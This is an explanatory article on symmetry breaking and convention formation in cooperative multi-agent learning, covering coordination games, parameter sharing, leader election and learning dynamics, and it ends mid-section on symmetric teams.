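# How cooperating learning agents break symmetry and form conventions

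## Coordination games, symmetry and conventions

In the study of learning agents, symmetry breaking occurs when agents settle on one of several equally good ways to coordinate. A standard example is two drivers who meet on a narrow road. Each can swerve to their own left or right. They pass each other if both choose the same side and collide if they choose different sides. Neither side is better, yet drivers who meet repeatedly fall into a fixed habit, and so do computer programs that learn the task together by trial and error. Such a habit is a convention, and something other than the task determines which one forms.

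### Two small games

In *Modeling the formation of social conventions from embodied real-time interactions*, Freire, Moulin-Frier and colleagues (2020) call the drivers' problem "Choosing Sides" and give each driver a reward of 10 for passing and 0 for colliding. Dividing these rewards by 10 gives the matching game, in which two players get a reward of 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise.

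| Matching game | B goes left | B goes right |
|---|---|---|
| A goes left | 1 | 0 |
| A goes right | 0 | 1 |

In the XOR game, by contrast, the players earn a reward only if they choose different actions. The name comes from "exclusive or" in logic, which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis gives the everyday example of a dropped telephone call, where the two speakers reconnect only if one calls back while the other waits.

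| XOR game | B calls back | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A calls back | 0 | 1 |
| A waits | 1 | 0 |

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022) use this game to study learning algorithms in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) extends the game to more players and actions.

Each cell holds a single number because both players receive it. A game in which all players always receive the same reward is a common-payoff game. The players' interests never conflict, so if they do badly it is because they failed to coordinate. In everyday cases, interests often conflict in part. If the person who calls back also pays for the call, each would rather wait, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives that version payoffs of 2 for the one who waits and 1 for the one who calls. Freire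 and colleagues run their own simulations on a similar game, the Battle of the Exes, in which two former partners want to avoid each other and only one of the two coffee shops in the neighbourhood is good. In such games the players must also work out who gets the better outcome, so applying the findings to common-payoff games takes some care.

A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions from what it has observed. The rule may involve chance, as in "left with probability 0.7". A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies in which no player could earn more by changing only their own policy. "Both left" and "both right" are equilibria in the matching game, since a driver who switches alone drops from a payoff of 1 to 0. In a third equilibrium, both drivers toss a fair coin and collide half the time. Neither can gain by changing policy alone, because left and right each give an average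 payoff of 0.5 against a partner who tosses a coin.

A player's best action depends on what the partner is likely to do. If the partner goes left with probability *p*, going left has an expected payoff of *p* and going right has 1 − *p*, so left is better when *p* is above one half. Lewis shows that such thresholds depend on the payoffs. In one example, coordinating on the first action gives a payoff of 3 and coordinating on the second gives 1, but if a player takes the first action while the partner takes the second, both get −26. The first action is then the better choice only if the player is more than 90% confident that the partner will take it too. With equal payoffs, the threshold is exactly one half, so even a slight tendency by one player towards an action gives the other a reason to favour it.

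Agents can learn to respond to such leans through reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that brought more reward. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, in small steps that raise the expected reward. Value-based methods estimate how much reward each action leads to and favour the action with the highest estimate. *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020) uses a variant in which each agent has its own neural network and learns only from its own experience. Such an agent needs no payoff table or theory of its partner, and learns about its partner's habits only through its own observations and rewards.

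### Tasks that unfold over time

The two games last one move. For longer tasks, researchers use the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) defines it using a set of agents, a set of world states, a set of actions and a set of observations for each agent, and a fixed number of time steps. Probabilities govern the initial state, the transitions between states and what each agent observes.

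At each step the world is in some state *s*. Every agent receives its own observation, which may show only part of that state, and chooses an action on the basis of everything it has itself seen and done so far. Together the choices make up a joint action *a*. All agents then receive the same reward *R*(*s*, *a*), and the world moves to a new state *s*′ with probability *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*). The agents' policies together form a joint policy π, whose value is the total reward it earns on average:

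*J*(π) = E[ Σ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) ]

Some versions discount later rewards. The process is "decentralised" because each agent acts on its own history, and "partially observable" because that history may not reveal the full state. The card game Hanabi, a popular test in this field, has both features because players see their partners' cards but not their own. The matching game is the simplest case, with one state, one step and nothing to observe.

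### Symmetry as relabelling

A symmetry is a relabelling that leaves the game as it was. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate it with a robot in a room whose goal lies exactly in the middle. Turn the map upside down, exchange the commands "up" and "down", and the robot faces the same task as before. In general, a relabelling φ is a symmetry if, for all states and joint actions,

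*P*(φ(*s*′) | φ(*s*), φ(*a*)) = *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) and *R*(φ(*s*), φ(*a*)) = *R*(*s*, *a*),

and if the same holds for the probabilities of observations and, in most versions, of starting states. In a one-move game this comes down to keeping the payoffs the same, as Wang and Lawry (2026), in *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems*, show.

Hu and colleagues relabel states, actions and observations. Treutlein and colleagues also let the relabelling exchange the agents, and for the present subject that addition matters a good deal. Both small games keep their payoffs if the two actions trade names for both players, and both keep them if the two players trade places. But the swaps do different things to the solutions:

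| Relabelling | "Both left" in the matching game | "A calls, B waits" in the XOR game |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the two actions | becomes "both right" | becomes "B calls, A waits" |
| Swap the two players | stays the same | becomes "B calls, A waits" |
| Swap both | becomes "both right" | stays the same |

Two drivers who settle on the left break the symmetry between the actions but not between the players, since they behave alike. Two callers must also break the symmetry between the players, because they succeed only if they act differently. A pair running one shared policy can therefore win every matching game, but Fu and colleagues prove that it can win at most half of its XOR games on average.

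Some games are symmetric only when exchanging the players is combined with renaming their actions. In Matching Pennies, a game of pure conflict, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. Exchanging the players alone changes the game. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) still counts it as symmetric, because also renaming one player's two actions restores the payoffs.

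Agents that share a reward are not necessarily interchangeable. Wang and Lawry assign two agents to the same structural type only if some symmetry maps one to the other, and they prove that agents with the same reward can belong to different types. If only one of two robots can lift a box, symmetry breaking isn't needed to explain why that robot does the lifting.

A policy that breaks no symmetry is equivariant, meaning that relabeling the game relabels the policy in the same way. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) uses this property to separate equivariant joint policies from symmetry-breaking ones. In both small games, the only equivariant policy is to toss a fair coin, which earns an average reward of 0.5. The players must break the tie to earn the full reward.

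### Convention

The modern account of convention starts from a boat. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume described two men who pull the oars together by convention, "tho' they have never given promises to each other". Lewis turned this picture into a definition with the help of game theory, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes his account, with the work that followed it, as arguably still the received view in philosophy. On Lewis's analysis, a regularity in how the members of a group behave in a recurring situation is a convention if

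1. everyone conforms to it;
2. everyone expects the others to conform;
3. everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
4. everyone wants full conformity, provided that at most one person is holding out;
5. there is another regularity, incompatible with this one, of which everyone would want the same if it had taken hold instead.

Lewis adds that all this must be common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

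A convention is mainly identified by two features. It is self-sustaining, because nobody has a reason to leave it while the others stay, and it is arbitrary, because another pattern would also have worked. Freire and colleagues check for both in the example of the drivers. Left and right would each work, and once the drivers have settled on one, a driver who deviates alone does worse. The coin-tossing equilibrium fails this test, because a driver whose partner tosses a coin loses nothing by favouring one side, so nothing holds the pattern in place. Lewis's first, rougher definition excludes such cases, because it counts a regularity as a convention only if anyone who departed from it alone would do strictly worse.

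The clauses about expectations fit people better than they fit trained networks, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records objections to them even for people. Ken Binmore and Richard Moore attack the common-knowledge condition. Tyler Burge imagines an isolated society whose members believe that theirs is the only possible language. He argues that the language is still conventional, because its arbitrariness depends on their situation, not on what they believe. Köster and colleagues go further and argue that habit learning can produce conventions without any reasoning about others. In their reading of Hume's boat, the rowers find their rhythm by trial and error, and must find a new one the same way when the wind changes. For learning agents it therefore makes sense to keep the two marks and drop the mental clauses. A convention is then a self-sustaining pattern of behaviour that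 solves a coordination problem which another pattern would have solved as well.

For Lewis, a practice can be a convention even when circumstances favor it. American cars have the steering wheel on the left, most people are right-handed, and the highway patrol punishes anyone who drives on the wrong side. Lewis still considers driving on the right a convention because each driver would switch if everyone else did. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor treats arbitrariness as a matter of degree that depends on how likely each outcome was to emerge. Suppose that 95 of 100 training runs end with both agents on the left. That outcome is still a convention on Lewis's test, but on O'Connor's measure it is much less arbitrary than an outcome that only half of the runs reach. Both descriptions are useful because agents can reach one outcome much more often than another even when the payoffs are equal.

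Some conventions have everyone do the same thing, such as driving on the same side of the road. Others give people different roles in a joint plan. In Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone exchange used to cut off local calls after three minutes, and residents came to follow the rule that the original caller calls back. The rule could as easily have been that the older of the two calls back. Lewis holds that the difference between "same action" and "different actions" is spurious, because it depends on how one describes the actions. If we describe the options as "call back if and only if I made the call" and "call back if and only if I did not", the XOR table becomes a matching table.

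This is right about payoffs, but for learning agents the redescription works only if each speaker can observe who made the original call. The bare XOR game has no such cue. In another of Lewis's examples, four campers avoid searching the same ground for firewood by each taking a compass direction, and Morgan always goes north. Each camper's role depends on who they are rather than on a cue, so a single rule that mentions no names could not produce this arrangement.

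### Self-play, cross-play and the absence of design

Whether a convention is arbitrary shows up when agents change partners. In self-play, agents train or take a test with the partners they learned with. In cross-play, an agent from one training run meets a partner from another. Take two runs, X and Y, each of which produces one agent for seat A and one for seat B. For two players, the cross-play score that Forkel and colleagues define is the average over the two mixed pairs:

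*J*(X, Y) = ½ [ *J*(X's agent in seat A, Y's agent in seat B) + *J*(Y's agent in seat A, X's agent in seat B) ]

If run X settled on "both left" and run Y on "both right", each scores 1 in self-play, and both mixed pairs score 0. In the XOR game, mixing agents from two runs with opposite roles gives one pair in which both call and another in which both wait. Treutlein and colleagues describe robots that learn to swerve left or right, with the direction varying randomly between runs, so they crash half the time with partners from other runs. If a share *q* of runs settles on left, two independent runs agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which is 0.5 when *q* is 0.5 and 0.82 when *q* is 0.9. A high cross-play score can therefore mean that agents avoid arbitrary choices, or only that most runs make the same one. In larger tasks such as Hanabi, cross-play scores often fall far below self-play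 scores.

These conventions are of interest only if nobody designed them. "Without explicit design" excludes three things: a designer who assigns the roles ("agent 1 leads"), a programmer who writes the rule ("always keep left"), and a reward that is higher for one convention than for its mirror image. If "both left" earned a reward of 2 and "both right" a reward of 1, swapping the actions would change the reward and so would no longer be a symmetry. Lewis's campers also fall outside the definition, at least at the start, because they divided up the directions by explicit agreement, whereas the telephone rule in Oberlin developed without one.

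This report still covers symmetry breaking that comes from ordinary features of training, such as random starting weights, noise in exploration and the order in which agents act. It also covers small penalties that a designer added for some other reason, such as one for sharp steering, though these are a borderline case because a penalty that happens to fall more heavily on one side also makes the game itself asymmetric. Something of this sort is needed because the payoffs alone give agents no reason to prefer one of two equally good options. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's general theory of how rational players should choose among equilibria tells two people who must pick the same one of two equally good restaurants to each choose at random. People solve this problem through experience or with a focal point, which is an option that stands out without having a higher payoff, such as meeting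 at the clock at noon. Agents that start from random weights have no shared culture, so they must find a difference in themselves, in what they observe or in the course of their learning.

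## What lets identical agents act differently

Differences are hardest to find when the agents are exact copies of each other. Under parameter sharing, a programmer trains one network and gives every agent a copy. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* describes this as standard practice for teams of interchangeable agents. Copies can solve the matching game but get stuck in the XOR game.

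### Copies in the XOR game

Suppose the two speakers on the dropped call run the same deterministic policy, so the same observation always leads to the same action. Both observe a dead line, so either both call back and find the line engaged, or both wait. The reward is 0 either way, and more training can't help, because every deterministic policy the pair could share has one of these two outcomes.

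Random choice helps identical copies act differently, but only up to a point. If each copy independently calls with probability *p*, exactly one calls with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This reaches its maximum of 0.5 when *p* is one half, which is the limit that Fu and colleagues prove for shared policies. Even then, half the time both copies call or neither does, and the call fails.

When *n* players choose among *n* actions and the team earns a reward only if everyone chooses a different one, copies do best by choosing all actions with equal probability. Only *n*! of the *n*ⁿ possible combinations of choices contain no repeats, so the chance of success is *n*!/*n*ⁿ, which falls quickly as *n* grows.

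| Players and actions | Chance that all choose differently | Chance that a given player clashes with someone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.0004 | 0.61 |

The last column matters when a task rewards partial success. Lee, Sathish and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on why teams need a coordinating signal while they act, study *N* identical agents that choose among *N* lanes with room for one agent each. The team gains 1 for every agent that has a lane to itself and loses *c* for every agent in a shared lane. An agent is alone if the other *N* − 1 agents all avoid its lane, which happens with probability (1 − 1/*N*)ᴺ⁻¹. The chance of a collision is therefore

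1 − (1 − 1/*N*)ᴺ⁻¹,

which rises from 0.5 for two agents towards 1 − 1/*e*, or about 0.63, for very large teams. So the chance that everyone succeeds vanishes as the team grows, while the share of agents that collide levels off at just under two thirds. That can still be ruinous. In a large team the average payoff per agent approaches 1/*e* − *c*(1 − 1/*e*), which is negative once *c* exceeds 0.58, whereas a team with one agent in each lane would earn 1 per agent. Lee and colleagues also prove that choosing all lanes with equal probability is the only equilibrium in which all agents use the same policy, so better optimisation would not get the copies out of it.

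### An impossibility result for identical processors

Computer scientists had met the same obstacle decades earlier in networks of identical processors. Such a network often needs to elect a leader, which means that one processor ends in a "leader" state and all the others end in a "non-leader" state. In 1980 Dana Angluin proved that in many networks no deterministic program can do this.

Itai and Rodeh's *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks* retells the argument with four processors in a ring. Processors on opposite sides of the ring start in the same state, run the same program and receive the same messages, so their states still match after every step. If one is elected leader, the one opposite is elected at the same step. The program therefore either elects two leaders or never finishes.

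The proof holds only if the processors have no names, all run the same program, and that program makes no random choices and must stop after a finite time with a correct answer. The network must also look the same from more than one position. In a line of three processors, for example, the middle one has two neighbours and the others have one, so a program can make the middle one the leader. Angluin stated the layout condition using coverings, an idea from topology that *Symmetry Breaking in Anonymous Networks* explains. No such program can elect a leader if the network maps onto a smaller one so that every processor's surroundings look the same in both. A one-way ring of four processors maps onto a one-way ring of two this way.

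A program also can't rely on uneven message delays to separate identical processors if it must be sure to finish, as Fokkink proves in *Leader Election for Anonymous Networks*. A lucky delay might separate two processors, but every processor in the ring starts in the same state, and whatever step one takes, the others can take the same step in turn, which makes the ring symmetric again.

Communication alone does not make identical agents act differently. Angluin's processors can exchange any number of messages and still remain identical. If two identical callers could text each other before acting, they would send the same text.

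Random choices separate identical agents. Itai and Rodeh give each processor in a ring its own random number generator and elect a leader in phases. In a phase with *a* processors still in the running, each becomes a candidate with probability 1/*a*. Candidates send tokens around the ring so that every processor can count them. A sole candidate becomes the leader. If there are several candidates, only they enter the next phase, and if there are none, the same processors try again. The average number of phases levels off at about 2.44 as the ring grows. The processors need to know how many of them there are. Without at least a rough estimate, no program that always stops can keep its probability of error within a fixed bound.

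*On Learning to Coordinate* (Case, Jain and colleagues, 2003) proves that programs learning to coordinate with others are more powerful with a limited number of random bits than any deterministic program. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* cites the 2005 journal version for a stronger claim, that agents without names cannot coordinate unless they have shared random bits. The 2003 paper claims only a gain in power. The stronger claim does hold for a single round of the XOR game, because deterministic copies always choose the same action.

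Here, "shared" means that each caller draws its own random bits and then shows them to the other. If both instead looked at the same public coin flip, they would still be identical and would make the same choice.

Identical agents can act differently because they have different labels, because their random draws differ, or because they have already acted differently.

### Labels

The simplest way to let identical agents act differently is to number them and let each one observe its own number. A single shared network can then learn the rule "call if you are agent 1, wait if you are agent 2", which needs no randomness and never fails. The numbers let one policy produce two different actions, but training must still settle which agent does what, because the opposite rule would work equally well.

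Agents can use any difference they observe as a label. In Oberlin, the label was who had made the original call, which the callers could tell. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* reports a similar effect in a task where agents gather food that reappears at random places. A network with no mechanism for breaking symmetry did about as well as the paper's full network, because agents in different places see different things and so can act differently.

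An order of play is another kind of label. The Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT) is a network that chooses the agents' actions in a fixed order, taking earlier choices into account. In the XOR game, the second agent only has to do the opposite of the first. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* objects that identical agents without names must first agree on who goes first, which is as hard as the XOR game itself. Choosing in turn also takes longer with each added agent. The objection is strong for machines that meet without any preparation, but much weaker when one operator trains the whole team and can number its members. The paper does not claim that its method coordinates better than MAT where a fixed order is available.

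Fixed labels tend to produce fixed roles, which can be unfair. In *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning*, Cigler and Faltings consider two players who compete for a resource that only one can use. The equilibria in which the same player always gets it are efficient but unfair, while the equilibrium in which both choose at random is fair but inefficient. The unfairness doesn't matter in a common-payoff game, where all players receive the same payoff. When it does matter, agents can use random draws to be both fair and efficient, provided they can see each other's draws.

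### Random draws

The method that *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* proposes, Diamond Attention, works on this principle. It changes how a network uses attention, the mechanism by which a network calculates how much weight to give each of its inputs. At every time step the following happens:

1. Each agent draws a random number between 0 and 1.
2. Each agent broadcasts its number, so everyone knows all the numbers.
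3. Each agent compares its own number with the others and ignores every agent whose number is lower. To do this the network adds −∞ to that agent's attention score, which brings its weight to exactly zero.
4. Each agent runs the shared network on what remains and acts. All agents still see the whole task, such as the places that the team has to occupy.

If the two callers draw 0.7 and 0.3, the caller with 0.7 ignores its partner and the caller with 0.3 takes its partner into account. They feed different inputs into the same network, so it can give them different actions. In a larger team, the agent with the highest number ignores all its teammates, the agent with the lowest takes all of them into account, and no two agents ignore the same set of teammates. The agents draw new numbers at each step.

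Two agents almost never draw the same number, but they may well draw the same string of random bits if the string is short. The paper proves that *n* identical players who each broadcast *k* random bits can solve the *n*-player XOR game with a probability equal to the chance that all their strings differ. For two players this probability is 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, which is 0.5 with one bit each, no better than tossing coins, and 0.999 with ten bits each.

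The draws break the symmetry between the players but don't determine which one should call back. "The higher number calls back" and "the lower number calls back" are equally good rules, so training has to settle on one as a convention. Agents from two training runs that had settled on opposite rules would both call or both wait every time they met, however many bits they exchanged.

The experiments compared Diamond Attention with MAT and six other learning methods. Each cell in the table below gives two success rates. The first is when agents always take their policy's most probable action, and the second is when they choose at random according to its probabilities.

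| Method | Two players | Three players | Trained with two, tested with three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six other methods | 0 / 0.5 | 0 / 0.22 | 0 / 0.22 |
| MAT | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0.44 |
| Diamond Attention | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Diamond Attention without the ranking | 0 / 0.5 | 0 / 0.22 | 0 / 0.22 |
| Diamond Attention with dropout instead of the ranking | 0 / 0.5 | 0 / 0.22 | 0 / 0.22 |

The six other methods score exactly what the theory predicts for copies, which is 0 without randomness and *n*!/*n*ⁿ with it. Dropout, in the last row, is perhaps the most informative result. This common technique switches off parts of a network at random, so the agents had plenty of noise, yet they did no better than agents tossing coins. The paper concludes that the higher score comes from the ranking, not from randomness alone. This agrees with the argument about coin tosses, because an agent that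 cannot see its partner's noise cannot adjust to it.

After training with two players and three actions, Diamond Attention never succeeded with a team of three, although choosing actions at random would have worked 22% of the time. A likely reason is that two players need only two roles. If the network has learned one action for the higher number and another for the lower, a third agent must choose the same action as one of its teammates, and the team fails every time. The ranking extends to any number of agents, but the network's learned way of using it may not. Training with five players also failed to converge, even with extra intermediate rewards. At that size, random play succeeds only 4% of the time.

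The ranking did carry over to a new team in a larger task. The researchers trained agents on one battle in SMACLite, a simplified version of the video game StarCraft, and tested them on a bigger battle without further training. Diamond Attention won 49.7% of the bigger battles, while the versions with dropout or without the ranking won none. But on the original battle, it won only 83% of the time, while the other versions always won. Soldiers in a battle stand in different places and face different enemies, so this result is better evidence of adapting to a new team size than of telling copies apart.

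### History

Agents that meet repeatedly can use what happened last time. Suppose two speakers' phone line keeps dropping, and after each drop both toss a coin to decide whether to call back, until exactly one of them calls. Their histories now differ, because one remembers calling and the other remembers waiting. If both then follow the rule "do what you did when it last worked", they will act differently the next time the line drops, without tossing a coin.

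In *Learning How to Cooperate* (1990), Haller and Crawford analyse how players with identical preferences coordinate when they face the same problem repeatedly. In their examples, players use precedents as focal points. A past success stands out from the other options simply because it happened. In 1999, Craig Boutilier built a similar procedure into a planning algorithm, whose agents choose at random among the best actions until they find a combination that works.

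The wait is short for two players. Each round succeeds with probability one half, so the first success comes in round *t* with probability (½)ᵗ, and the average is

1 × ½ + 2 × ¼ + 3 × ⅛ + … = 2 rounds.

On average, the pair fails once before it succeeds, and it fails five times in a row only about 3% of the time. The same procedure is slow for large groups if everyone draws again after each failure, because *n* players then need an average of *n*ⁿ/*n*! rounds. That is 4.5 rounds for three players, 26 for five and more than 2,700 for ten.

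Bhaskar (1997), in *Breaking the Symmetry*, points out a gap in this solution. After a success, the players could either keep their roles or swap them every time, so that whoever called last time now waits. Bhaskar calls the first rule "bourgeois" and the second "egalitarian". Either one works if both players follow it, and Haller and Crawford mention both without preferring one.

Take two rounds, with a reward of 1 for each success. The first round succeeds half the time. If the players follow the same rule, a success in the first round guarantees one in the second, and after a failure they toss coins again, so the second round succeeds with probability ½ + ¼ = ¾. If one keeps and the other swaps, a success in the first round guarantees a failure in the second, and the probability falls to ¼. The average totals are:

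| | B keeps | B swaps |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| A swaps | 0.75 | 1.25 |

Bhaskar's table prints 1.5 where the arithmetic gives 1.25, but this doesn't affect the argument. The players are in a matching game. They now have to settle which rule to follow instead of who should call, and the payoffs give them no way to decide that either. If they pick a rule by tossing a coin, their average total is 1, the same as if they ignored history and tossed coins in both rounds. Goyal and Janssen had made a similar criticism in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?* (1996).

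The second problem arises for agents that work out their rules separately, but not for copies of one network, which automatically follow the same rule, whatever it is.

Treutlein and colleagues show the clash in its simplest form. Two agents each pull one of two levers, see what the other did, and pull once more. They score 1 in each round if they chose the same lever and −1 if they did not. All the sensible policies start with a random pull and pull at random again if the first round failed. After a success, agents following "repeat" stay with the lever that worked, while agents following "switch" move to the other one. Two agents that follow the same rule score 0.5 in total on average, but an agent that repeats and one that switches score −0.5. That is worse than the average of 0 from pulling at random in both rounds, because the mismatched pair always fails in the second round if it succeeded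 in the first.

The clash also occurred in practice when agents were trained with other-play, a method meant to prevent arbitrary conventions. Some independent runs learned "repeat" and others "switch", so agents from different runs were often incompatible. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that everyone could use the same tie-breaking rule, such as one that favours the policy with more strongly correlated actions, which is "repeat". But designers who can't agree on "repeat" or "switch" beforehand may not be able to agree on a tie-breaking rule either. Treutlein and colleagues also find an arbitrary tie-break unsatisfactory, and think a natural bias towards simplicity, which all designers might share, would be a better reason to repeat.

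The problem is hardest with exactly two levers. If there were three and the agents had matched on one, "repeat" would still pick out a single lever, but "switch" would leave two levers with no basis for choosing between them.

Bhaskar finds a different solution, which requires a slight conflict between the players' interests. Suppose that in the telephone problem the person who waits gets 2 and the person who calls gets 1. If the players keep their roles after connecting in the first round, the one who waited collects 4 in total and the caller only 2, so each is inclined to wait. Bhaskar's formulas imply that in the first round each waits with probability 0.71 and they connect 41% of the time, which gives each an expected total of 1.62. If they instead swap roles after connecting, a first-round success is worth 3 to both, whoever calls first. Neither then has a reason to prefer waiting, so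 each waits with probability 0.5, they connect half the time, and each can expect a total of 1.83. Swapping is better for both, and Bhaskar assumes that rational players will choose the rule that is best for everyone if exactly one such rule exists.

In theory, even the slightest conflict makes swapping better than keeping, but the advantage shrinks with the square of the difference in payoffs. If waiting yields 1.1 instead of 2, swapping is worth only about 0.003 more than keeping, out of a total of 1.31. A perfectly rational player would still swap, but an agent that learns by trial and error would hardly notice the difference. The argument also weakens when the game never ends. Players who value the next round at more than half as much as the present one then have infinitely many equally good rules, and again need a way to settle on one. A common-payoff game has no conflict, so the argument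 gives no reason to prefer swapping or keeping.

Bhaskar started by observing that pure coordination is harder for rational players than for players of limited rationality. A fully rational player sees that the two rules are equivalent and has no reason to choose one over the other, but a player who repeats whatever worked last time doesn't have to compare them.

### When the right roles keep changing

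Labels, draws and precedents all help agents settle into roles. Lee and colleagues argue that this isn't enough when the roles need to change. They accept that numbering the agents solves their lane game as long as the best assignment stays the same. But if the best assignment depends on something no single agent can observe, such as a bottleneck at the other end of a warehouse, a fixed rule like "agent 1 takes lane 1" will go out of date. The agents won't know when this has happened or what rule they should use instead.

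In one example, four agents run for 200 steps. A hidden assignment determines which lane each agent should take, and it changes every 25 steps. A coordinator sees the assignment and tells each agent its lane every *k* steps. If *k* is 25 or less, the coordinator catches every change, and the team's recovery time grows in proportion to *k*. If *k* is larger, the coordinator misses some changes and agents stay in the wrong lanes. In one configuration, the team's total reward fell from 670 to 432 when the coordinator stopped working.

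The example was bound to support the argument, because the coordinator has information that the agents lack. Four agents with different names and different networks would also fail without that information, so the agents fail because they lack it, not because they are alike. The case for a coordinator also depends on what the agents can learn from their own mistakes. If they only found out whether the whole assignment was right, random guessing would succeed once in 4⁴ = 256 steps on average, which is about ten times longer than each assignment lasts. If each agent could tell whether its own lane was right, it would need at most four tries, and the agents could use their history to replace most of what the coordinator provides.

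Lee and colleagues limit their claim to teams under a single operator who already monitors the whole system, such as warehouse robots or computing jobs in a data centre. They leave out self-driving cars, which plan individually and have to coordinate with strangers.

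## How learning turns a small difference into a convention

Two callers that learn separately can start almost identical and end up in opposite roles, because learning enlarges any difference between them. The XOR game is simple enough to work this out exactly.

### How a small gap grows

Let *p* be the probability that caller A calls back and *q* the probability that caller B does. The expected reward is the chance that exactly one of them calls:

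*J* = *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*).

A policy-gradient learner changes its own probability at a rate equal to the slope of *J*. The slope is 1 − 2*q* for A and 1 − 2*p* for B. If B calls less than half the time, A's slope is positive and A calls more, which makes B call less. If both call exactly half the time, both slopes are zero.

Two quantities describe what happens near that point. The gap, *p* − *q*, measures how differently the callers act. The shared lean, *p* + *q* − 1, measures how far they favour the same action. Subtracting and adding the two slopes gives

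d(*p* − *q*)/d*t* = 2(*p* − *q*)

d(*p* + *q* − 1)/d*t* = −2(*p* + *q* − 1)

The gap therefore grows as e²ᵗ while the shared lean shrinks as e⁻²ᵗ. If the gap starts at 0.01, the callers divide the roles completely when 0.01 × e²ᵗ = 1, at about *t* = 2.3. Time is the number of updates multiplied by the size of each step, so with steps of 0.01 the callers need about 230 updates.

| Time | A calls | B calls | Gap | Expected reward |
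|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.505 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.537 | 0.463 | 0.07 | 0.503 |
| 1.5 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.20 | 0.520 |
| 2 | 0.773 | 0.227 | 0.55 | 0.649 |
| 2.3 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.99 | 0.995 |

The reward hardly moves for the first two thirds of this time because it equals ½ + ½(gap² − lean²), and the square of a small gap is tiny. Someone who watched only the reward would think the callers were learning nothing, then see them coordinate quite suddenly.

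The size of the starting gap has little effect on when the agents divide the roles. A gap ten times smaller delays this by only 1.15 units of time, and a gap of one in a million grows to 1 by *t* = 6.9. But the sign of the gap determines who calls and who waits. The gap can come from random starting weights, a low-level action bias or luck in the first few rounds.

Luck is enough to create the first difference because real learners estimate the slope from the actions they happen to take, rather than following it exactly. Suppose both callers start with exactly a 0.5 probability of calling, and in the first round A calls and B waits. Both receive a reward of 1, so A becomes more likely to call and B more likely to wait. In the simplest policy-gradient method, a failed round gives a reward of 0 and changes nothing, so the first success creates the gap that later rounds enlarge.

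Other learning rules change the speed of learning but not its direction. One example is the replicator dynamics, which models how successful actions spread and also approximates some reinforcement learning methods. It multiplies the slopes above by *p*(1 − *p*) for A and *q*(1 − *q*) for B, so learning slows as the probabilities approach 0 or 1. A gap of 0.01 then takes about 13 units of time to reach 0.99.

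In the matching game, the slopes are 2*q* − 1 and 2*p* − 1, so this time the shared lean grows as e²ᵗ and the gap shrinks. Both drivers end up on the left if *p* + *q*, the sum of their probabilities of going left, starts above 1, and on the right if it starts below 1. For example, if one driver starts out going left 70% of the time and the other 40%, both end up on the left because the first driver's preference is stronger.

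A method for training language models, described in *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026), has much the same dynamics. It trains two models on questions without giving them the correct answers. Each model samples several answers to a question, and each answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the other model's most common answer. The models therefore earn the same reward for agreeing on a wrong answer as for agreeing on the right one. In a simplified version with one correct and one wrong answer, and equal learning speeds, both models end up right if their starting chances of being right add up to more than 1, and otherwise both end up wrong. For example, if one model starts out right 70% of the time, both would end up right if the other starts at 40%, but both would end up wrong if it starts at 20%.

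The training improved the models by 3.0 to 7.9% on average across seven benchmarks, so they must have initially favored the correct answer often enough for the gains to outweigh the losses. Models from the same family agreed sooner, but models from different families were more accurate for most of the training.

### What parameter sharing removes

If the two callers share one network, *p* always equals *q*, so the gap is always zero. The expected reward becomes 2*p*(1 − *p*). Its slope, 2 − 4*p*, is positive when *p* is below 0.5 and negative when *p* is above it, so training moves *p* to 0.5 and keeps it there. The expected reward is then 0.5, the most that a shared policy can achieve.

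In the same lucky first round, A calls, B waits, and both receive a reward. A's update makes the shared network more likely to call, and B's update makes it more likely to wait. At *p* = 0.5 these two changes are equally large, so they cancel out.

Sharing does not cause this harm in the matching game, where the reward is *p*² + (1 − *p*)². The slope is 4*p* − 2, so any small preference for one side grows until both drivers always choose that side.

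### Stability of the shared coin toss

*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) extends this analysis to all common-payoff games with finitely many players and actions. Its example has two self-driving taxis, Auto and Mobile, and two groups of passengers, one that needs to go home and one that needs to go to work. The team earns 2 if the taxis drive to different places and 1 if they drive to the same place. This is the XOR game with 1 added to every payoff, so the team earns 1.5 on average if each taxi tosses a fair coin to choose its destination.

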